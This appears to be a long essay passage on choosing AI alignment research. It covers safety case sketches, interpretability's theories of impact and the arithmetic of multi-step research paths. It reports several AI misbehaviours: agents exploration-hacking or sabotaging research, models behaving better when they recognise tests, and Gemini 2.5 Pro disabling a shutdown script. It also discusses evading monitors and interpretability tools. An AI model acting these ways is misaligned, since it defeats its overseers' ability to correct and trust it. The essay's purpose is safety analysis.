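The solution requires a goal that does not depend on how the AI interprets human words, because an AI that keeps improving itself may change the concepts it uses. An imaginary computer with unlimited computing power would have to choose desirable actions when given this goal, and researchers would then need to design a real AI that chooses well enough. The goal also has to remain good from some point onwards, whereas many proposals work only up to some level of capability.

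The team also used backchaining to decide what to leave out. Carado found questions such as what GPT-4 wants confusing because they were the wrong questions, and considered most attempts to control the inner workings of current systems a mistake. Leaving out this work could save researchers years if the story at the top of the page is right. If it is wrong, very little of the programme would remain useful, because every branch depends on the belief that safety requires a new kind of AI with a fully mathematical goal. Xu warned that backchaining can make people fixate on one path when there are many, and Orthogonal seems especially vulnerable to this.

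Carado expected the plan to fail in most possible futures, perhaps in more than nine out of ten. Carado answered the objection that a new kind of AI would take too long to build by saying that Orthogonal might one day ask the large AI companies to merge with it and help. The companies would have to agree, and the plan gives them little reason to. One reader, replying to *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, liked the backchaining but wanted to see the approach applied to easier problems. Such a trial would be a good addition, because without it the team could go a long time before learning that the top of its tree was wrong.

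### The safety case as a very strict path

A safety case applies the same discipline to a particular system. Anthropic, which has published sketches of such arguments, wants a safety case to be clear and checkable, and ideally to put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It says a full one "could easily be hundreds of pages long".

A sketch is much shorter. Its writers set out the argument a developer would like to make, including evidence that does not exist yet, and see which parts are missing. This turns a document about a system into a research path, with the top claim as the end state.

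Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) give an unusually detailed example in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine an AI company using a slightly superhuman system to do AI research. One copy answers the developers' questions and cannot run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours, does as much research as a human would in one or two weeks, and sends back something like a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked results.

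The company trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human, or a simulation of one, judges. The company hopes that a dishonest debater will lose because its opponent can point out the flaw in its argument, even when the judge could not have found it alone.

The top claim is that the system will not cause unacceptable outcomes. For the agent, it depends on four key claims joined by AND:

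| Key claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game | A proof that affordable players of this standard exist, and signs that more training brings little improvement | No known way to rule out that the agent is avoiding some winning strategies |
| An agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | A proof that the debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive one, and trials of human judges | Systematic errors by judges, and answers that small changes in probability might overturn |
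| During use, the error rate stays below ε, a limit somewhat higher than ε′ | Continued training through debates about the agent's answers and actions | Evidence that the company has set this training up correctly |
| An agent with error rate ε cannot cause unacceptable harm | An expert estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Agents that learn to do more harm with fewer actions, or spread sabotage over a long time |

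Exploration hacking could undermine the claim about good play. An agent might avoid certain strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. It could then settle into fairly good play while hiding, for example, a counterargument from humans. Buhl and colleagues therefore need an "exploration guarantee", or evidence that the agent is not passing up large rewards. They suggest ways to get one, such as training another model to predict the reward from further exploration, but admit that they don't know how to do it robustly and call this a major gap.

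The link between good play and correct answers is indirect, since nobody can check the answers directly. The sketch compares the debate with a hypothetical process that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each one. That process would be far too large to run, but a debate between strong players might give the same result, much as one game of Go is evidence of who would win many. The comparison fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument, meaning a false one whose flaw neither side can find with realistic computing power. The authors were optimistic that a new form of debate would prevent this. They would still have to show that the exhaustive process itself gives true answers, and they expected good human judging to be one of the hardest parts.

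For the claim about harm, the sketch compares the number of bad actions that sabotage requires with the number the agent is likely to take. In an invented case, an agent takes 2,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1 percent, so it averages two bad actions per run. If sabotage requires twenty, the company looks safe. If the agent improves until it needs only three, and errors occur independently, about a third of runs would include at least three. The agent could also average two by taking no bad actions in nine runs and twenty in the tenth, so the company has to know how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

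The diagrams add two features that a researcher could use in an ordinary path. Wherever a claim is split into parts that do not strictly imply it, a side-claim must explain why the parts are enough, which puts the forward reading in writing. The diagrams also include "defeaters", hypothetical facts that would undermine the evidence. For example, a debater might give the same word different meanings in different parts of an argument, so that each part looks right but the whole is false. Boxes with no evidence stay blank, including the one under the belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to good play, which the paper calls "mostly a hunch".

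Five areas of research follow from the gaps:

- *Better forms of debate.* These would need to defeat obfuscated arguments at a reasonable computing cost and catch debaters who change the meaning of their terms.
- *Experiments.* Debate has helped judges in several studies where the debaters had information the judges lacked, but this has not carried over to settings with little or no such difference.
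- *Exploration hacking.* Researchers could deliberately train models to do it and then test countermeasures on them.
- *High-stakes uses.* If a single bad action could be catastrophic, correcting the agent afterwards would be too late.
- *The step from honesty to alignment.* An agent that answers questions correctly may still not do good alignment research.

The sketch then became the basis for the alignment section of AISI's research agenda. This is reasonable evidence that working back from a top claim can produce a programme of work, though not that the programme will succeed. Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. Their top claim also falls far short of every end state in the previous section, since it covers only one cautious company's research assistant. They hope such an assistant could do alignment research for more dangerous systems, but the steps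 from the assistant to that research also need to be written out.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to a decision companies face now. OpenAI argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

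Much of the advice concerns training itself. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean their training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. They should keep a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that the model does not learn to hide it. They should also use partly trained models to attack their own sandboxes (the sealed environments in which models work), keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and monitor runs live. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how companies use or release the finished model.

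According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior leaders should review the safety case, each able to veto the run, and the managers in charge should answer for it in their performance reviews. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for instance to grade another model.

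These practices are useful answers to "who acts in this step?", which many research paths leave blank. But a company could follow every one and still need to explain why, together, they make a particular run safe enough. thezvi worries about this habit of listing practices. He thinks the whole list would be a great improvement on current practice, but doubts that even this would add up to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

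By November, OpenAI had invited outside assessors to examine some claims directly. thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research agreed to assess four: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. This is much closer to a tree. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record in internal use means little unless the company could have detected an attempt.

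Safety engineers may object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without the practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases mostly justify systems that developers have already built, whereas engineers in older industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This criticism applies to a case that a company writes the week before a release. OpenAI partly addresses it by requiring documentation before training continues, and the debate sketch goes further by considering what evidence developers would need before they have the system.

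OpenAI has since tied the idea to common rules for the industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this, and a path to a world without unsafe superintelligence would depend on enforcement.

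### When each form is worth its cost

A single concrete story is worth writing before almost any project. It may take five minutes, or a few evenings if the answer is unclear, but that is little time compared with a year of misdirected work. A team choosing an agenda should spend longer and draw the tree, because a single story does not show which steps have substitutes.

Failure stories suit people who know a system well and can describe how it might do harm, such as engineers reviewing a company's training run. They are less useful to someone who expects disaster from causes nobody has listed. A programme built wholly by backchaining makes most sense for people who think existing methods won't lead to a solution, and they should look early for an easy way to test the belief the programme starts from.

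A safety case sketch requires a specific technique, system and setting. Without these, the writer would have to invent most of the details, and the diagram would look more rigorous than the thinking behind it. A full safety case is worth hundreds of pages only when someone has to decide whether to train or use a real system. A doctoral student choosing a thesis topic doesn't face that decision, and would probably learn more by looking through the debate sketch for a blank evidence box that she could fill.

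## Step three: suppose the project succeeds and list what remains

A doctoral student who finds a blank evidence box in the debate sketch can work out what filling it would achieve before she spends three years on it. Suppose she chooses exploration hacking and succeeds completely, so she can detect it in any model. The company in the sketch would then have the exploration guarantee it lacked. It would still have to deal with obfuscated arguments, judges' systematic errors and the step from honest answers to good alignment research. She would have closed one major gap and left at least three open, which would be a very good result for a thesis.

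The "what if we actually solved this" question applies the same exercise to any project:

1. Without thinking about the project, list the problems that stand between the present and the end state.
2. Write down the project's full stated aim and grant it.
3. List the problems that would remain in a world where the project had met that aim.
4. Compare the two lists entry by entry.

Critics tend to assume too little at this step, objecting that the method will never work. That may be true, but it belongs in an estimate of the project's odds. Supporters often assume more than the project itself would achieve. If the aim is to build a detector, success means only that the detector works, so getting a company to act on its alarm stays on the list of what remains.

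The list of problems that remain if the project succeeds may be shorter than the original list. It may be unchanged, if the project was never aimed at anything on it. Or the original problem may be hidden in the project's aim, because the team could only meet that aim by solving the problem. This is hard to notice, because assuming the aim is met makes the remaining list look very short. To catch it, the researcher also has to ask what the team must solve to meet its aim, and which part of the planned work would solve it.

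### Samin's questions

Mikhail Samin, who thinks the field is not on track to solve the hard parts of alignment in time, asks researchers to imagine that their work "goes as planned" and leads to powerful AI agents. He asks whether they would understand exactly why the system was aligned, what it optimised for, and why that target was good enough. He also asks whether they would have prevented every optimisation process that might arise inside the system, and whether they would have solved outer alignment, which means giving the system a training goal that matches what people want.

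He suggests practising on a simple design. One AI learns to predict how a person would rate behaviour, and another learns to produce behaviour that the first expects the person to rate highly. If this succeeds completely, up to superintelligence, the result is a system that understands people extremely well and does everything in its power to get a high rating from a predicted person. The designers wanted an AI that does what people intend, and they still don't have one. Criticising only the accuracy of the predictions would miss this problem, because the design becomes more dangerous as the predictions improve.

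Samin also criticises plans to build a system from many models that watch one another to prevent any of them from staging a coup. Even if this works, the system as a whole still pursues some goal, and nobody has made sure that the goal is good. An advocate of the approach pointed to Google, whose parts are fairly well aligned with the company and do not stage coups. Samin replied that Google refrains from terrible acts partly because of the law and partly because people who value human lives work there. A system built entirely from unaligned models would include no one with those values.

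Almost no project could claim to have prevented every internal process of the kind Samin has in mind, so his questions don't help much in telling better projects from worse ones. They also rest on the assumption that the work ends in powerful agents that someone has to align. A team that wants to gain time, or to use a confined system only for mathematics, could answer "no" to all of them and still have shortened its list of what remains.

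### Soares on truthful AI

In July 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed a range of research plans with one problem in mind. He calls it the "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI's abilities start to carry over to many new tasks but its alignment does not. He wrote the review mostly as dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers, and warned that he had probably misunderstood or oversimplified some of their proposals. He added that solving the sharp left turn would be necessary but not sufficient, and that he endorsed work on other real problems.

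The imaginary Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes training AIs to be truthful. Developers could then ask an AI whether it was plotting to deceive them, and how to fix it if so. Soares agrees that truthfulness would be nice to have, but asks how developers would get it into the system and keep it there after the sharp left turn.

Soares compares the proposal with building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This should be easier, because diamond is just carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, and the AI doesn't have to be corrigible, meaning willing to let its operators correct it. Soares thinks people have basically no idea how to build even this. They could train an AI to make diamond-like things in many settings, but he would expect it to do something else once it became capable enough, much as humans invented birth control even though evolution had selected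 them for having descendants.

Making an AI reliably truthful would also require keeping a highly capable system directed at one chosen target, and truthfulness would be a much harder target to specify. It depends on what the operators believe, which translations of the AI's alien concepts into human ones count as manipulative, and what the AI can honestly leave out. Soares concludes that the proposal amounts to wishing the tricky problems were solved.

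The example shows why it is not enough to assume the project achieves its aim. If developers had a truthful superintelligence, their list of problems would be far shorter, and Soares himself says this would be an enormous advance. But most of the improvement comes from the assumption. One way to check is to replace the project's key word with another desirable property. If the plan reads just as well with "diamond" in place of "truth", it uses nothing about truth that would make the hard part easier.

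Soares says that Cotton-Barratt suggested to him, but only when prompted in person, that truth-telling might generalise more readily than making diamonds. If someone could support that claim, it would rescue the plan. A defender might argue that any capable system needs an accurate picture of the world, so it already represents the difference between true and false. This seems a decent reason to expect the concept of truth to survive, but a much weaker reason to expect the AI to keep telling people what it believes.

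A proposal to train a second system, alongside the AI, to report what the AI knows has the same problem. When the AI suddenly becomes more capable, the reporter may fall behind. Soares compares this to brain-imaging tools that work well on every animal up to the primates but cannot interpret abstract mathematical thought. If the reporter keeps up, it has become a powerful mind too, and developers have to keep it truthful as well. The lie-detector team would have to do the same if it replaced its small probe with a large model.

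John Wentworth's plan does better at this step. He suspects that concepts have a common format, which researchers could master and use to understand even an alien mind. Soares doubts this but says that success on the plan's own terms would address the hard problem. In the dialogue, the imaginary Wentworth then admits that he now spends most of his time on describing human values instead. A research agenda can therefore pass this step even though the work its researcher is currently doing has yet to be tested.

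### Replies to Soares

Much of the disagreement is about whether the sharp left turn belongs on the list. In Soares's account, Vivek Hebbar argues that every training step that rewards good results teaches the system both how to succeed and what to aim for. If so, training could make the system capable and aligned at the same time. Soares answers that many of the capability gains may come from outside training, as many human abilities are stored in culture and textbooks rather than in genes. If Hebbar is right, training for truthfulness is a sensible plan and the diamond comparison is much less convincing.

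Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is half of a composite character in the review whom Soares calls "fairly straw". Shah explained his own views in a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, though not in reply to Soares. He expects people to see problems coming. He accepts some risk that alignment will fail to generalise once AIs are powerful enough to take over, but thinks researchers can already work by trial and error on underlying challenges such as overseeing superhuman systems. Wiblin pressed him on this, and they discussed why success with current models is not strong evidence about superhuman ones.

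Two people can therefore run this step on the same project and get different results because their first lists differ. Knowing this is still useful, since they can stop arguing about truthfulness and argue about where an AI's new abilities will come from.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour, often by reading its internal computations. Their most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer the model completely. Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), which he wrote in one to three hours, lists 19 arguments for how such work might reduce the risk from AI. A small discussion group rated "force-multiplier on alignment research" highest, followed by checking models for deception. In one entry, Nanda asks whether anyone needs a theory of impact for understanding how these systems work.

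In a comment on the list, Shah asked something very close to "what if we actually solved this?" Suppose an audit reveals perfectly whether a finished model is dangerous. If the model is safe, it would have been safe without the audit. If it would kill everyone, its developer doesn't release it, but someone else still causes the catastrophe. To improve on that outcome, the developer would have to gain time by convincing others of the danger, which adds several more conditions. Shah preferred to use interpretability during training, where it might prevent the deception.

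A year later he wrote that he had understated the value of audits, because rivals who know that a company checks its models thoroughly may feel less pressure to race it. Another commenter said that an audit helps directly only if the developer can understand and fix what it finds, since training a new model is not like tossing a coin again after it lands on tails. For example, after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it still had to train a better model, and its decision did not bind any rival.

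In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie rejected most of Nanda's list. He criticised the idea of listing every feature in a model (roughly, every concept it represents) and checking each for danger. If researchers did this and found a feature that responds to guns, the system might be dangerous, or it might just be good at recognising guns. Segerie argued that danger lies in high-level abilities and in how harmless parts combine, so even a complete list of features wouldn't show whether the model is dangerous.

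Segerie also asked what would follow if interpretability succeeded completely, under the heading "Even if we completely solve interp, we are still in danger". He thought that enough coordination between people would prevent a catastrophe, but that no amount of interpretability would. This is a good reason to keep coordination on the list. It does not count against interpretability in particular, because a version of the argument applies to alignment research in general, as Segerie acknowledged.

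In the discussion of Segerie's critique, Richard Ngo objected that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Segerie replied that this "proves too much", because it would protect any research direction from scrutiny. Shah defended interpretability as a bet on new capabilities that researchers could use to build alignment techniques that do not exist yet. Both defences are reasonable, but they show only that a project might remove problems from the second list, not that it would. Someone choosing between projects can give those possible solutions some weight, though less than they would give to a problem the project would clearly remove.

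Segerie later wrote that some of his claims were no longer correct. He had grown more hopeful, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into many separate features. Nanda's team, meanwhile, was becoming less hopeful.

### What Google DeepMind changed in 2025

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering models. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mostly by how accurately and sparsely they could reconstruct a model's activity. In hindsight, the team could not say how useful a smaller reconstruction error was. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful but looked unrealistic, and nobody knew how to draw a conclusion about safety from an imperfect one. The team's tests found that classifiers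 built on the autoencoders' features mostly did not cope better with unfamiliar data.

It now asks researchers to choose a "North Star", meaning an intermediate goal on the way to a good outcome from advanced AI, and a proxy task that they can attempt on current models. Success on a good proxy task would make them believe they had moved closer to the North Star. This applies the "what if we actually solved this" question to a single experiment, and lowering reconstruction error does not meet the standard.

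The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity linked to this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and the much more complex autoencoders did no better.

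Before this work, the list included "alignment tests may only measure whether a model knows it is being tested". Afterwards, developers had a partial remedy for one model. They still had to find out why the model misbehaved, stop the misbehaviour, and show that the remedy would work on more capable systems. They also had to rule out the possibility that the subtraction itself had caused some of the misbehaviour, which Google DeepMind considered unlikely in this case.

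Another of the team's investigations supports Segerie's view that interpretability is often unnecessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers investigated this by reading the model's written reasoning and didn't need to examine its internal computations. The reasoning showed confusion about which instruction took priority. When they told the model that shutdown did, it always complied.

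Ngo also objected to this direction in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He complained that large parts of the field did not even aspire to solve misalignment, though he considered the DeepMind work more principled than most of what he had in mind. Shah answered that most progress in the world comes from "marginalist" approaches. Another commenter agreed with Shah, saying they did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought such work could greatly reduce the risk.

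Shah's point shows that if researchers only count the entries they can cross off, they give no credit to a project that makes a problem smaller. For example, one project might reduce a problem's chance of causing disaster from 20 to 15 percent, while another removes a problem that carried a 2 percent chance. The first is worth more, even though it crosses nothing off the list. It would help to write a rough size beside each entry and to split large entries into parts that a modest project could finish. A researcher who defends a project for shrinking a problem still has to say which one, and why it would shrink for the systems that matter.

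### Perfect, partial and unreliable interpretability

The value of interpretability depends heavily on how good it gets:

| Problem | Perfect | Partial | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out why a model did something harmful | Solved | Often solvable with other evidence | Some guesses worth testing |
| Showing that a model is not deceptive | Solved | Open | Open, with a risk of false comfort |
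| Making a model pursue the intended goal | Easier, but open | Mostly open | Open |
| Deciding what the goal should be | Open | Open | Open |
| Getting rivals to act on the findings | Open, with excellent evidence | Open, with some evidence | Open, and false alarms may cost trust |

Perfect interpretability would give developers a complete and correct account of any model, including how it would behave in situations it has never encountered. They might then know exactly what is wrong with a model's goals and still have no good way to change them. According to Soares, interpretability would solve the hard problems only if the tools kept working on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, the system happened to be easy to aim, and developers understood it well enough to aim it. Perfect tools would guarantee the first condition and help with the third. They might also speed up AI progress,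 leaving less time for the remaining problems. Segerie noted that one technique for reading a model's intermediate computations had proved useful for making models run faster.

Few defenders of interpretability now promise complete understanding. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* calls complete understanding down to the neuron level "neither likely nor desirable". Anyone asking what would remain if current work succeeded should therefore suppose only partial understanding, since that is the stated aim.

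Wiblin summarised Nanda's hope in mid-2025 as picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps. Taken literally, this would catch 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, and miss 19 percent. Suppose a second safeguard checks for the same things and misses 20 percent. If the two fail independently, together they miss just under 4 percent. If they fail on the same cases, they still miss 19 percent, and a model trying to hide something would make their failures overlap more. So when a team describes interpretability as one safeguard among several, it next has to show that the safeguards fail on different cases.

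Partial tools are much better at detecting scheming than at ruling it out. In a companion post, Google DeepMind proposed investigating single harmful acts, such as a model inserting a security hole into monitoring code, to find out whether the model was scheming or confused. Researchers can answer that question with evidence about one event, but to show that a model never schemes, they would have to rule out scheming in everything they had failed to see. The model might not even have a plan for them to find. Segerie quotes Evan Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what to do in a jungle. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may likewise have no plan to do so, and still take the chance when it comes.

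The limits of partial tools matter less for some end states. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that interpretability research would be justified even if it added nothing to the safety of superintelligence, as long as it helped with the powerful systems that come before it. A team aiming for a safe handover of alignment research could accept that limit, but a team aiming for permanently aligned superintelligence could not.

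Unreliable interpretability methods give some wrong answers, with no sign of which ones are wrong. They can still suggest explanations for researchers to check against the model's behaviour, and Google DeepMind still values sparse autoencoders for this. Unreliability becomes a problem when nobody can check the explanations. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that tools meant to monitor a model's thoughts by putting its internal activity into words can describe thoughts the model never had. A company that trusted such a tool might drop other safeguards, which would make its list of remaining problems longer than before.

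Training a model against an interpretability tool can make the tool unreliable. In 2022 Nanda doubted that such tools would keep working under this training. He was more hopeful about using them to audit finished models, since a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look to someone inspecting its internals. He wrote that he would have no clue how to hide a deceptive thought from aliens reading his mind. A commenter replied that a fairer comparison was five-year-olds reading his mind, whom he could probably fool. An argument for training against the tool was that it might remove simple deceivers before any of them became sophisticated. By 2025 Google DeepMind expected that enough training pressure would break all such interventions, and was most hopeful about gentle ones that nudge a model from one solution to another.

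### Benefits that do not depend on the result

A researcher whose second list looks much like her first may answer that she never expected her result to solve anything. A commenter on Shlegeris's talk about his cruxes made this case well. The commenter cared about solving the technical problem, but also valued research for training people who could tackle later problems, building the credibility safety researchers need for developers to use their solutions, and showing which systems are risky so people are less likely to build them. Someone replied that these benefits were plausible and important, and that researchers should think about which of them they are aiming for.

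These benefits are real, but each needs its own path. For credibility, it might look like this:

*developers trust the researchers* AND *the researchers later have a solution worth using* AND *the developers use it because of that trust*

If the project's goal is trust, supposing that it succeeds means assuming that the trust exists. Every technical problem is still on the list of what remains, so somebody else has to be working on the solution.

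The same applies to training. If a programme produced two hundred excellent researchers, all the original problems would remain until those people worked on them, so the path to a solution has to include what they do next. Segerie's favourite argument for interpretability was outreach, because its puzzles attract talented people to AI safety, but he also thought too many junior researchers stayed in interpretability. An organiser of ARENA, a training course, answered that its final projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork rather than produce impressive research. That is a good aim, and the organisers can check whether they have met it by looking at what participants can do afterwards.

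Indirect benefits also give little reason to choose one project over another. A student who spends a year on a disconnected problem learns to run experiments and write papers, but she would probably learn the same from a connected problem of similar difficulty. Training is a reason to choose the disconnected project only if it teaches more, takes fewer resources or suits beginners better. One reader of Segerie's critique thought interpretability met this condition because it was almost the only thing junior researchers could work on productively.

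## Telling a plausible step from a hand-waved one

A researcher can cross almost any problem off her list by writing a step that deals with it. For example, "Developers check the model for deception and repair what they find" removes two of the lie-detector team's worst problems from its list, but it doesn't show whether the team has a method in mind or has only named the result it wants. A critic can ask six questions about the step to find out.

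### Six questions

*Is there a mechanism?* The author should be able to explain how one condition brings about the next. "If we penalise all the cheating our detector flags, the model will cheat less in the ways the detector can see" passes, because training makes penalised behaviour rarer. Knowing the mechanism also helps the team spot a risk, since the same training favours cheating that the detector misses. "As more people study interpretability, the field will learn to align models" fails because, although more people will probably write more papers, the author hasn't explained what they might find or how it would help.

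*Is there a precedent?* OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after bad results in its own tests, so there is a precedent for a company holding back a finished model because of such results, but there is none for a company stopping all training for five years because of them. It also matters how often the precedent occurs. In a 2022 list of hopeful possibilities, Akash and Thomas suggested that a newcomer to alignment might find a solution everyone else had missed, as gifted individuals have in other sciences. That does happen, but a planner needs to know how often a field of a few hundred people has produced such a person by the time it needed one.

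*Could the step fail a test today?* The lie-detector team's carry-over step could, because the probe's accuracy on research mathematics might drop to the level of guessing. "The probe will start to generalise once models are capable enough" could not, because no result from a present model would count against it. An author can sometimes make such a step testable. For example, Akash and Thomas suggest that networks may become easier to interpret as they approach human level, because they will begin to use human concepts, and that the models of 2022 were hard to read because they fell between simple models and human-level ones. Any unreadable model is consistent with this idea, but its supporters could fix that by naming the level of ability at which models should become easier to read.

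One test of a step is whether it identifies who would act and why they would want to. "A cloud company watches for theft of the model, because it would lose its biggest customer if the model were stolen" identifies both. "Society makes sure that every developer installs the detector" identifies neither. Orthogonal's hoped-for merger with the large AI companies has actors but no stated motive.

*Does it still hold for much more capable systems?* As *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* points out, engineers work within bounds. They know roughly how much force a bridge has to bear, and most cryptographic guarantees assume a limit on the attacker's computing. People working on alignment often cannot set such a limit. The step "Staff read the system's plans and reject the dangerous ones" fails this test because it stops working when the staff can no longer follow the plans. "Inspectors can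 tell whether a developer has altered its training records, because the developer published a cryptographic fingerprint of them" does better because it holds against any system that cannot break the fingerprint method, a limit the author can state. A step needn't hold for every possible system, but its author should say which systems it holds for.

A step is hand-waved if it only restates the goal. "Find a training signal that makes the system want what its operators intend" does this, since anyone who could do that would hardly need the rest of the path. "Show that a probe trained on easy statements works on slightly harder ones" passes this test because it is a smaller task that someone could finish without having solved alignment. New words can hide a restatement. "Make the system wise enough not to misuse its power" only replaces alignment with wisdom, and Soares made the same complaint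 about truthfulness.

A good step can fail one of these questions. For example, really new science has no close precedent, and a step in a mathematical proof needs nobody but the mathematician to act. A step that lacks a mechanism or only restates the goal has a more serious problem, because nobody can tell from it what to work on.

The answers should also affect the probability the author assigns to the step. People who have no idea often write 0.5, which is very generous for a step with no mechanism, no precedent and no possible test.

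### What one weak step does to a path

All the figures here are invented. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have held.

| Path | Probability that it all holds |
|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Four steps at 0.8 and one at 0.02 | 0.008 |
| The same, with the weak step at 0.10 | 0.041 |
| The same, with the weak step at 0.02 and one strong step at 0.9 | 0.009 |
| The same, with the weak step at 0.02 and all four strong steps certain | 0.02 |

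Replacing one step of probability 0.8 with one of 0.02 makes the path forty times less likely to hold. Raising that weak step to 0.10 would make the path five times as likely, while raising a strong step from 0.8 to 0.9 would make it only an eighth more likely. Even if all four strong steps were certain, the path's probability would be only 0.02, because a path can't be more probable than its weakest step.

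A team that spends a year on a strong step may therefore do excellent work and hardly change the path's chance of success. The weak step still may not be the one to work on first, since its probability may be 0.02 because nobody knows how to raise it. But a more accurate estimate would be most useful there. If the weak step's probability is really 0.2, the path is ten times as likely to succeed as its author thought.

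Alternative routes help, but often less than they seem to. Suppose that three routes lead to the end state and each has a probability of 0.1. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27.

Now suppose that the routes are three technical methods, and that all of them need a developer to delay its release long enough to use them. The delay has a probability of 0.2, and each method then works with a probability of 0.5. Each route still has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, but together they give

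0.2 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.175.

With ten such methods the total would be just under 0.2, and adding more could not raise it above 0.2. Ten fully independent routes would give 0.65. Anyone who defends a project as one of many routes should therefore look for a step that the routes share. The shared step is often something outside the research, such as a company's willingness to wait.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

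A critic can misuse this arithmetic. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. The entry *multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass, from "Free-for-all" to "Endgame". Silver gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is just under 2 percent.

By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Two stages at 50 percent would have left him with a 25 percent chance, but prediction markets gave him about 75 percent. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, accepted that a low estimate in advance might not have been crazy. He objected to the way Silver had reached it, and described three mistakes that people make when they multiply stages:

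- They don't update enough on the earlier stages. Someone estimating stage five has to imagine a world in which Trump has already won four times, and ask what that world must be like.
- They overlook other ways to reach the result. Trump won so many delegates that the "Endgame" never took place.
- They avoid extreme probabilities. If people hesitate to say 0.99, a critic can make anything look improbable by adding stages.

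The last mistake is easy to show with numbers. Suppose a claim is 90 percent likely, and a critic splits it into 24 conditions that all have to hold. A reader who gives each condition 0.95 gets 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29. To get 0.9, she would have to give each one about 0.996, which sounds overconfident but is right.

The first mistake is harder to avoid. Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that someone can revive them later. Kaufman had multiplied about thirty probabilities. A commenter worked out that these implied only about a 3 percent chance that someone would be frozen and stay frozen without mishap. If that did happen, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, in which case research on revival would probably be doing better too.

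Paths in alignment contain many steps of this kind. For example, suppose one developer adopts a safety method, then its main rival does, and then a government requires it. If each step is given a probability of 0.3, the whole path gets 0.027. But if the first developer has adopted the method, there is probably better evidence for it and more public concern. Probabilities of 0.6 for the rival and 0.7 for the government might then be fairer, which would raise the total to 0.126, nearly five times as high.

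Yudkowsky recommended never reasoning in stages, which goes too far. Commenters on his post complained that once a style of argument has been named a fallacy, people can dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. Several thought Kaufman had not made the mistakes in question. One commenter, who had taken part in a large forecasting study called the Good Judgment Project, recalled that its top forecasters used stages all the time. Studies of gambling choices also found a bias in the other direction. People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, because they start from the probability of one of them and adjust too little.

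Someone who can list the steps in a path can also estimate the probability that the whole path works before multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If her overall estimate is 0.3 and the product is 0.01, she should look for why they differ before trusting either figure. It helps to merge steps that would succeed or fail together, and to describe in a sentence the world where the earlier steps worked before estimating the probability of the next one.

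Pointing out the fallacy does little to defend a path that has one step with a probability of 0.02, because the objection to that path doesn't depend on how many steps it has. The path's author can reply that the step is likelier than it looks, or that there is another route, but not that the critic has split the path too finely. One very weak step is therefore much better evidence against a project than ten slightly doubtful ones.

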